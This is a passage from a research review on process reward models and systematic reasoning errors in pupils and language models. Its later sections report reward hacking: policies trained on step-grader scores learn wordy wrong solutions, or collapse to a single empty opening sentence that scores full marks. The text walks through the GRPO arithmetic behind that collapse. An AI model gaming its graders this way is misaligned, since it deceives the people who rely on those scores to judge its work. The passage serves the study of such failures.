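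By combining a few missing rules with a few general repairs, Brown and VanLehn reproduced many of the bugs they had found in pupils' work. Their theory also produced some procedures that they thought were too odd for any child to use. They added filters to exclude these, but one filter also excluded a bug that real pupils have. They presented the theory as work in progress and considered its account of incomplete procedures inadequate. The idea of a repair still explains why a bug can be both wrong and consistent, because a repair is a sensible response to a gap in what the pupil knows.

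### Which problems expose a wrong rule

Detailed marking can't distinguish a bug from the correct method on problems where both produce the same steps, as with the two rules for filling the blank in 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The smaller-from-larger bug shows only when a problem needs borrowing, and the borrow-from-zero bug only when the digit to borrow from is 0. The choice of training problems therefore matters as much as the detail of the marking. However, if a model writes out its rule, such as "take the smaller digit from the larger" while solving 58 − 23, a good grader can object even though the answer is right.

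On 53 − 28, where the methods give different answers, a step score can locate the error in the units column. To catch it, the grader has to check that the step fits the problem as well as that its arithmetic is correct. A model with the bug may write "8 − 3 = 5", which is true, but the problem calls for 3 − 8 in that column.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters to imitate linear-equation solutions that contained a misconception, such as expanding a(bx + c) to abx + c. Models trained on a single misconception also applied it to problems where it didn't belong. Mixing in correct solutions stopped this, even when they made up only 25 percent of the data. Models trained on final answers without steps did not learn the misconceptions, however much data they had. The study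 used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it suggests that supervising steps can teach a rule when supervising answers fails, and that a model needs contrasting examples to learn where the rule stops applying.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Exams work for people partly because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the same questions may prove little about a model if models misunderstand concepts in other ways. They use "potemkin understanding", after the false façades of Potemkin villages, for cases where a model passes the questions that would establish understanding in a person but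 still gets the concept wrong.

The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first defined a concept and then had to use it in three ways: judging whether an example fitted, producing an example under given constraints, and editing one so that it did or didn't fit. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 27 percent of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. The CORE paper, which presents a method for training models on mathematical concepts, reports a similar gap between stating a theorem and applying it.

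These failure rates are high, but they don't establish that people don't fail in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks; they argue from examples that a person who understood the concept would not make such mistakes. But people can recite definitions they can't use, which Star's description of superficial conceptual knowledge allows for. The models tested are also from 2024 and early 2025, well behind current ones.

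A second test addresses bugs more directly. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether its own output was an example. A model with a stable misconception would agree with itself, because it would use the same wrong rule both times. On average the models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases, but the rate varied widely. It was about 32 percent for GPT-4o and 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52 percent of the editing tasks. Because it was so consistent, its failures might be more like bugs, though nobody checked whether they followed a rule.

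### Do models know the prerequisites?

Another way to look for structure is to compare answers to different questions. Knowledge space theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, treats a subject as a set of concepts, some of which depend on others, so a learner who has mastered a concept should also have mastered its prerequisites. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, applied this theory to eight models and to the records of 18,066 pupils, using 4,118 school mathematics questions. A language model labelled each question with concepts from New York State's mathematics standards, and the known dependencies between concepts determined each question's prerequisite questions. For every question a learner got right, the researchers then checked how many of its prerequisite questions the learner also got right.

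| Learner | Questions right (%) | Prerequisites right, given a correct answer (%) | Correct answers with every prerequisite right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 79.6 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5 | 93.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0 | 86.2 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9 | 86.2 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 31.1 |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the last column, but that measure penalises occasional errors very heavily. The average question has about 16 prerequisites. Qwen3-80B was wrong on 7.5 percent of questions, and a model that made errors at random at that rate would get all 16 right only 29 percent of the time (0.925¹⁶ ≈ 0.29). Pupils in practice records also tend to answer only some of the questions, so they have fewer prerequisites to get right for a perfect record.

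The middle column is more informative, because it would be about equal to the first if success on a question had nothing to do with success on its prerequisites. It is 14 points higher for pupils but only about one point higher for these four models. The models were about as likely to fail the elementary questions as any others, which is unusual for pupils. A manual check of 400 questions found only 79 percent correctly labelled, but the gap in the last column was about the same on the verified questions, with 81.6 percent for pupils and 55.7 percent for the best model.

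Cui and colleagues also gave models three solved prerequisite questions before the question they had to answer. This changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by −0.56, +0.70 and +0.50 points. Solved questions on the same skill helped more. They think this suggests that models match patterns instead of building on prerequisites, but a model that already knew the prerequisites would also gain little from seeing them again.

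### Are models' errors as systematic as bugs?

Some language models' errors are clearly consistent. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Most subtracted a smaller number from a larger one almost perfectly but failed when the answer was negative. With five solved examples in the prompt, every model got the size of a negative answer right at least 87 percent of the time, but only one gave the correct signed answer more than a third of the time. Answering 3 − 8 with 5 looks a lot like the pupils' error of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. The models always chose their most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the error, and it appeared across five ways of wording the problem.

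This "bug" differs from a child's because the models' internal activations contained the correct sign, but the models didn't use it in their answers. A simple classifier could tell from those activations, with at least 99 percent accuracy, whether the answer should be negative. Instruction-trained versions of the same models scored between 88 and 100 percent, so the error was also much easier to remove than Benny's.

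Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a subtler wrong rule for adding numbers. A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right must choose the first digit before working out the carries. Under the rule they propose, the model looks only one column ahead. The tens digits here add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units, and the model has to guess between 3 and 4. They predicted 97.4 percent accuracy on the first digit, close to what two models achieved. But this calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the prediction should be 95 percent. Their better evidence is that the two models did well on problems where looking one column ahead is enough and poorly where the tens digits added up to 9. Both were small models answering without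 written steps, and a model that writes out the addition from the right doesn't need the rule.

The broadest comparison uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started from a program that solves each puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it reproduced a particular wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers from people and about half of those from models. In both groups, the rules in these programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones and often fitted only some of the example pairs.

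This suggests that many errors have a structure, and that the structure is similar in people and models. It doesn't show that the errors are bugs in Brown and Burton's sense, because a bug has to predict what the same learner will do on the next problem. LeGris and colleagues fitted programs to one answer at a time, after seeing it, and often found several programs for the same answer.

### Misconception or noise?

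Random sampling and prompt wording may explain the other half of the errors, and many of the contradictions that Mancoridis and colleagues found. Models usually draw their tokens at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a prompt without altering its meaning moved accuracy by tens of percentage points. If a model defines a concept correctly in one query and misapplies it in another, it may have a misconception, or the error may come from random sampling or the wording of the prompt.

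The objection applies strongly to the prerequisite results. If a model's errors were random slips, its success rate on prerequisites would equal its overall accuracy, which is nearly what Cui and colleagues found for the strongest models. Patchy knowledge would produce the same pattern, as would bad translation of the questions into English, the language in which the models read them. One answer per question isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

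Repeated sampling can. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took at least 30 samples per question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across samples, and variance is the part that changes. If a model answers 53 − 28 with 35 every time, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered, variance makes up more of the error. Across the models and tasks tested, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports a result that fits the trend on easy questions. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of errors they repeated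 across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Noise explains many of the errors, but not all. Even an error that repeats may not come from a wrong rule. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in fixed problem templates and found that failures clustered on a few particular values and recurred across samples. A model that reliably fails on problems containing one particular number is consistent, but it doesn't have a misconception like Benny's. To show that a model has one, a researcher would have to state the wrong rule, use it to predict the model's wrong answers to new problems, and check that the predictions hold across samples and wordings.

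Reinforcement learning is much better at correcting random errors than consistent ones. If a policy trained with GRPO borrows correctly in two of eight attempts at 53 − 28, training makes borrowing more likely. If all eight attempts subtract 3 from 8 instead of borrowing, there is no better attempt to reinforce, even when a grader marks each step. The policy then has to learn the borrowing step from something else, such as a worked solution.

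## Whether models that grade steps can judge unfamiliar work

A PRM learns from examples, as a policy does, so it too may have learned a rule that works only on familiar material. Unfamiliar work can test for this, as it did with the pupils who rated methods they had not been taught. A PRM that has learned why a step is valid should accept valid work in an unfamiliar form and reject invalid work in the same form. Most studies of PRMs have tested only part of this, and the results depend a good deal on what makes the work unfamiliar.

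### Right answers with wrong working

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on steps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, people checked 200 solutions per model.

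One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, so the mistake counts only toward the trace error.

For each problem, the policy generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a grader picked one. The outcome-trained grader had learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, while the process reward model (PRM) had learned from people's judgements of about 10,000 steps.

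| How the policy learned | What picked the solution | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating worked solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
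| Imitation, then training on the outcome-trained grader's scores | Outcome-trained grader | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then training on the PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Policies that learned from final answers got nearly as many answers right as those that imitated worked solutions, but their working contained errors more often. The size of that gap is uncertain because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8 percent error rate in the first row would be 7.9 percent if both checkers had to find an error, and 31.7 percent if one were enough.

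The last row comes closest to step-level rewards. The policy proposed 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. Final-answer error fell from 14.1 to 12.9 percent, but trace error barely changed, since the difference between 3.5 and 3.8 percent is less than one solution in 200. For a policy that had already imitated worked solutions, nearly all the improvement in the working came from using a grader to select among its attempts. Training on a grader's scores helped more when the policy had never imitated worked solutions. In that case, using the outcome-trained grader's scores instead of checking final answers cut trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

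The outcome-trained grader had seen no step labels, yet its scores agreed with people's step labels 85 percent of the time and with the answer labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer to check it. They warn that the agreement with step labels may not hold in other fields, where bad steps more often lead to results that score well.

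The researchers also tested their policies on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Every policy got between 60 and 70 percent of the answers wrong, with no clear trend by type of feedback. Feedback on steps therefore gave no visible advantage in transfer in this early test, although the researchers checked only final answers.

### Choosing among finished solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems to create the PRM800K dataset. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model (PRM) picked the one with the highest product of step scores. Its choice was correct on 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent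 for an outcome-trained grader and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

The two graders differed in the solutions they had learned from as well as in the type of feedback. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained both kinds of grader on identical solutions, with the large PRM providing the labels instead of people. The graders trained with feedback on steps still performed clearly better.

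Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so their results show how well a PRM selects among finished solutions, not what a policy trained on its scores would learn. Such a policy might learn to exploit the scores, as policies did in *Reward Under Attack*.

The researchers tested the graders on unfamiliar material, using questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit, and from the AMC mathematics competitions. This time each method chose among 100 solutions.

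| Exam | Questions | Outcome-trained grader (%) | PRM (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

On all three AP exams, the outcome-trained grader did worse than a simple vote, so what it had learned from competition problems transferred badly. The PRM beat the vote on every exam. However, about 17 of the roughly 27 extra questions it got right came from the AMC, the exams most like its training problems. On the three AP exams, it beat the vote by about ten questions out of 150, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

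The exams also changed only the subject. The same model wrote both the solutions that people had labelled and the ones the PRM chose among, in the same line-by-line format. A PRM that had learned what this model's sound solutions look like could have done well on chemistry too.

### Accepting other methods and rejecting errors

Zhang and colleagues found, using a process reward model (PRM) trained on sampled labels, that picking a solution with the right answer is a different skill from finding the errors in a solution. Training on these labels never requires a PRM to distinguish a false step from an unpromising one.

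In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested directly how well models judge reasoning steps. They took correct solutions from the PRM800K dataset and had a language model rewrite them to add a particular kind of flaw, such as a missing condition, a contradiction between steps, or a theorem that doesn't apply. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, and its score combines performance on correct and incorrect steps so that guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8 on a sample. The best process reward model (PRM) scored 68.2, about the same as the best general-purpose models of the time (68.8), and the average PRM scored 57.7.

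Many of the low scores came from leniency. To see this, take the acceptance rates that Song and colleagues report and subtract the rate for wrong steps from the rate for correct ones, as in the pupils' judging test:

| Grader | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (PRM) | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B (PRM) | 95.5 | 78.8 | 16.7 |
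| ReasonEval-34B (PRM) | 79.1 | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking (general model) | 89.0 | 50.2 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 82.9 | 41.8 | 41.1 |

Not every PRM is lenient. In the same comparison, one called Skywork-7B accepted only 30 percent of the correct steps.

One part of the benchmark closely resembles the pupils' test. Another model, QwQ, wrote alternative correct solutions to the same problems, and the graders had to accept them. PRMs averaged 95.3 and people 96.2. These 165 items contain no wrong steps, so a grader could get full marks by approving everything. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, which accepted 87 percent of wrong steps elsewhere, scored 99.8. A high score means more for a PRM that also catches errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the largest PRM tested, scored 99.4 on the alternative solutions and had the best overall score of any PRM. It evidently doesn't reject a solution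 just for taking another route, but nobody planted errors in those solutions to see whether it would find them.

Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions written by QwQ, and found almost no relation between how often they chose correctly and their PRMBench scores. All seven chose correctly between 72.7 and 75.1 percent of the time, a range so narrow that a strong relation would be hard to detect. Even so, Math-Shepherd-7B, whose benchmark score of 47.0 was worse than chance, chose correct answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 65.5.

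A different test of unfamiliar form keeps the method but changes the order of the steps. To add the cost of three apples to the cost of two pears, for example, you can work out either cost first. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) reordered the steps of several thousand solutions, keeping each step after the ones it depended on. They had planted errors in about half of the solutions so that a grader could not do well by approving everything. They then measured how strongly each PRM's scores correlated with correctness before and after the reordering.

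The correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for Math-Shepherd and from 0.41 to 0.30 for Skywork, but only from 0.43 to 0.40 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Some reordered solutions may have been invalid, since annotators found faulty logic in 11 percent of a sample and the researchers couldn't check every solution by hand. But all the PRMs scored the same solutions, so this doesn't explain why the correlation fell so much more for some than for others.

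Math-Shepherd's sensitivity to order may be partly due to its training on sampled labels, which teach it to forecast success. Such a forecast can sensibly depend on how close the solution seems to its end, whereas a step's validity depends only on whether it follows from what came before. Sensitivity to order is therefore a bad sign in a model meant to judge validity, but it doesn't necessarily mean the PRM relies on superficial features.

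*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, PRMs typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better than the PRMs. A PRM may fail on these harder problems because it can't follow the mathematics, rather than because it favours familiar forms.

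### From mathematics to other subjects

PRMs seem to work better when the subject changes. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, both starting from the same 72-billion-parameter model. Each PRM then chose among programs written by three other models. The table gives the average score on four programming benchmarks.

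| Model writing the programs | One attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Programming PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM graded programs at least as well as the PRM trained on programming. This could mean that it had learned something general about sound reasoning. But the model it started from already knew a lot about programming, and training on mathematics may only have taught it to report judgements it could already make. Prompting the original model to grade the same programs and comparing its results with the PRM's would help to separate the two explanations. The programming PRM may also have been a weak baseline, because language models labelled all of its training steps, while people labelled part of the mathematics data.

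Chen and colleagues also investigated why the skill transfers. They estimated how much each weight of a reference model contributed to processing each solution, and compared the resulting patterns. Mathematics and programming solutions that PRMs had selected were more alike (30.95 on their scale) than unselected ones (26.75). They conclude that PRMs prefer solutions with similar underlying patterns.

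This result does not establish a preference for familiar reasoning, because it comes from comparing two sets of selected solutions with each other, not with the training data. Selected solutions are also more often correct, and if correct solutions resemble one another more than wrong ones do, a perfect judge of validity would produce the same result.

A broader comparison was less favourable to grading steps. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that standard PRMs did about as well as standard outcome-trained graders across 14 domains. Among graders that write a critique before scoring, those that judged whole solutions did best, and those that judged each step were not competitive. The paper attributes this partly to a PRM's risk of error growing with the length of the solution. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 5 percent of valid steps and a solution must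 pass every step. A valid 10-step solution would then pass 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a 50-step one only 8 percent. The PRM would therefore reject most long valid solutions even if their form were familiar.

Developers don't seem to be relying on transfer from mathematics alone. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that most PRM datasets are still mathematical and contain labelling errors. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a grader for biological laboratory protocols and cites others for science and medicine. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that look up documents as they reason. It checks both whether a step is logical and whether the retrieved text supports it. A grader trained only on algebra would not have been trained to make the second check.

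In mathematics, *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader of ordinary written proofs on labels from Lean, a language in which software can check each inference. These labels depend on whether a step follows logically, regardless of how it is written or how likely it is to lead to an answer.

### Grading models that reason at length

Work from a new kind of solver may be harder for a PRM to grade than work on a new subject. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, don't write like textbooks. Asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, one such model, Qwen3-8B, grouped the numbers into 50 pairs that each add up to −1 and got the correct answer, −50. It then questioned the result, tried the method on the first two, four and six numbers, looked for another approach, and checked again. An ordinary mathematical model, NuminaMath-7B, set out six numbered steps but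 added an extra 100 at the end and answered 50.

Both examples come from *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a PRM could guide four ordinary mathematical models and three reasoning models. At every step, the model wrote five candidate continuations, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored them, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the PRM.

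| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66 → 68.8 | 30 → 36.4 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 40 → 54.6 | 17 → 24.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 43 → 52.2 | 19 → 21.6 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 18.8 | 11 → 19.5 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 54 → 49.4 | 24 → 41.5 | 15 → 14.0 |
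| Qwen3-8B | 74 → 72.8 | 51 → 48.4 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72 → 70.0 | 47 → 46.1 | 15 → 14.3 |

The PRM improved all twelve results for the ordinary models but worsened eight of the nine for the reasoning models. In the ninth, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B rose from 24 to 41.5 percent on OlympiadBench, although Dontsov and colleagues write that the PRM gave reasoning models no benefit. The figure may be a misprint or a real gain that their summary leaves out. The losses range from 0.7 to 4.6 points, so several could be chance on their own, but a grader that worked as well for the reasoning models as for the ordinary ones should have produced gains.

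The reasoning models may have had less to gain, but that can't be the whole explanation. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B solved 74 percent of problems with one attempt and 75 percent at least once in four attempts, so a grader choosing among those attempts could add very little. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B rose from 54 to 65 percent on the same test, a bigger gain than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's (66 to 72), yet the PRM made DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B worse and helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

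Dontsov and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the PRM was responding to. A network processes text in layers, and the early ones mostly hold information about the words and symbols themselves. The researchers collected 12,000 steps from each model, along with their PRM scores. For each of the PRM's 28 layers, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict the final score, then tested it on held-out steps. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for.

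For the ordinary models' steps, R² was close to zero in the early layers and began to rise only around the middle of the network. For reasoning models' steps, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Dontsov and colleagues infer that the PRM judges reasoning models' steps by shallow features and doesn't really evaluate their mathematics.

The probes show that some surface feature correlates with the score, but not that it determines the score. Reasoning traces mix calculations with short remarks such as "let me check". If the PRM scores the two differently, a probe on an early layer could predict much of the variation in scores just by telling them apart, even if later layers judged each calculation properly.

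A second analysis used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 50 features in the PRM that responded mainly to reasoning models' text, 40 reacted to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters, and 10 to mathematical content. But the researchers picked these features because they distinguished the two kinds of text, so it isn't surprising that many of them track formatting. They didn't check whether the features affected the score. Switching the features off, or changing the formatting and leaving the mathematics alone, would show whether the scores depend on formatting.

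The way Dontsov and colleagues used the PRM may also have contributed. They treated any text up to a blank line as a step. A reasoning model often tries an idea, finds that it fails and moves on. A PRM can correctly give the failed idea a low score for its mathematics, but in doing so steer the model away from a useful attempt. Choosing among finished solutions avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues did this with QwQ, which is also a reasoning model, and the mathematics PRM improved on its single attempts in three of four programming benchmarks. But this PRM was much larger, and its average lead over a majority vote was only about one point.

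Earlier results also make it unlikely that the PRM rejects whatever a reasoning model writes. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 99.7 on QwQ's alternative solutions in PRMBench. However, those solutions averaged only 14 steps, so they may have lacked most of the backtracking that distinguishes reasoning traces.

To match the pupils' test more closely, researchers could take a reasoning model's correct trace, rewrite the same argument as numbered textbook steps, and plant the same error in a copy of each version. A PRM that judges validity should score the correct version higher than the flawed copy by about the same margin in both styles. If it could tell them apart only in the textbook style, its skill would depend on the form of the work, much as the procedure group's judgement improved only for the method they had been taught.

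## Step graders that reward the style of reasoning

In most of the tests so far, the models writing the solutions had never trained on the PRM's scores, so they had no chance to learn which mistakes it rewards. *Reward Under Attack* studied this risk in two stages, first editing solutions to see which changes PRMs noticed, and then training policies with PRM scores as the only reward.

### Changing the words and changing the logic

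For the edits, they used two PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step.

GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording or the order of words within a step. The other four damaged the logic or made the solution no longer match the question. For example, a solution about a man who walks 3 miles to work was paired with a question about the length of a rope, or with the original question changed to say 8 miles. In another edit, GPT-4o added the baseless assumption that two numbers were both greater than 20. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

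| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | Debatable | −0.07 | −0.20 |

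Rewording had little effect on either PRM's scores, as it should. Qwen's scores usually fell when a solution had changed numbers or a false assumption, though many solutions with a false assumption still scored high. Skywork's scores fell less in both cases. For false assumptions, this is partly because Skywork's score estimates how likely the final answer is to be right, and an assumption the solution never uses doesn't lower that likelihood. Some drops may also be small because the original solutions were flawed and already scored near 0.

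The result for swapped questions is unclear because the paper's text and table appear to disagree. The text says that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with changes clustering around −0.8, and that Qwen largely misses it, but the table shows a larger average drop for Qwen. Skywork's changes in the table have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15 percent of them can be −0.8 or lower, too few to match the text's description. The table also gives Skywork the same mean and standard deviation for swapped and removed questions, so it may contain a copying error. Whether the text or the table is right, at least one of the PRMs often gives a good score to the solution of a different problem.

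In the researchers' table, each PRM catches some faults and misses others, and different PRMs miss different faults. These results don't support a conclusion as strong as the researchers', which is that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. For example, changing 3 miles to 8 in the question left the solution just as fluent but lowered Qwen's score by 0.85.

### Grading without the question

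The last row of the table is consistent with an earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which graders chose among several solutions to each problem with the question present, removed, or swapped for another. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Solver and PRM | One attempt | Question present | Question removed | Question swapped |
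|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork-1.5B (16 solutions) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork-7B (16 solutions) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (8 solutions) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question reduced the PRM's gain very little with the strong solver, but the PRM could add only two or three points there anyway. With the weaker solver, removing it eliminated 1.9 of the 8.2 points gained, which is harder to dismiss. A wrong question hurt performance more than a missing one in all three cases, so the PRMs use the question when they have it. Changing the numbers in a question also affected scores much more than removing it.

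Xu and colleagues infer that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, without really understanding the problem. A more ordinary explanation for part of this is that solutions tend to repeat the facts they use. A teacher who reads "3 miles to work and 3 miles back" can check the sum without seeing the question, but can't tell whether 3 was the right number or whether the problem was to find the distance. A PRM that relies on the solution for this information can score genuine attempts at the problem fairly well and still reward a policy for a consistent solution to the wrong problem.

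### Training on the scores alone

*Reward Under Attack* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. A correct answer earned no reward unless the PRM scored the solution highly.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork as the grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, and its accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 percent, or about one of the competition's 30 problems.

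With Qwen as the grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0 percent. The policy now answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A solution's reward is its lowest step score, so a solution whose only step contains no mistake gets full marks.

GRPO makes this kind of collapse fast. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a problem contain an error and score 0.1, while the eighth stops after the opening sentence and scores 1.0. The mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces stopping after the opening sentence. Once all eight attempts do this, their scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer pushes the policy back toward solving problems.

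### How much of the gain was style

In the Skywork run, the policy might have learned to reason somewhat better without getting to the right answers. To test this, the researchers took its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and reworded them while keeping the mathematics. Better reasoning should survive rewording, but phrases that the PRM happens to like should not. The average score was 0.246 for the policy before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 once the trained policy's solutions had new wording:

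total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

gain lost by rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share of the gain due to style = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The paper calls the remaining 57 percent of the gain the content component, but it may not all come from better reasoning. Rewording changes only the phrasing. It keeps the length of a solution, the order of its parts, the amount of algebra, and any false steps. If the PRM gives higher scores to long solutions with many equations, a policy can gain by writing more equations, right or wrong, and that gain would remain after rewording. People would have to check the steps written before and after training to find out whether more of them were valid afterward.

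The 43 percent is also uncertain, because the researchers report no score for reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording lowered that policy's scores too, some of the 0.169 would be due to rewording itself rather than anything learned in training.

Still, a drop of 0.169 is large compared with the 0.02 drop from rewording ordinary solutions in the first test. The grader in the training run was a smaller version of Skywork, which may account for some of the difference. But training could produce such a difference even with the same grader, because it steers the policy towards whatever wording the PRM overrates, however rare that wording is in ordinary solutions. A PRM whose scores barely change when ordinary solutions are reworded can therefore still train a policy to adopt a particular style.

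### How each scoring rule goes wrong

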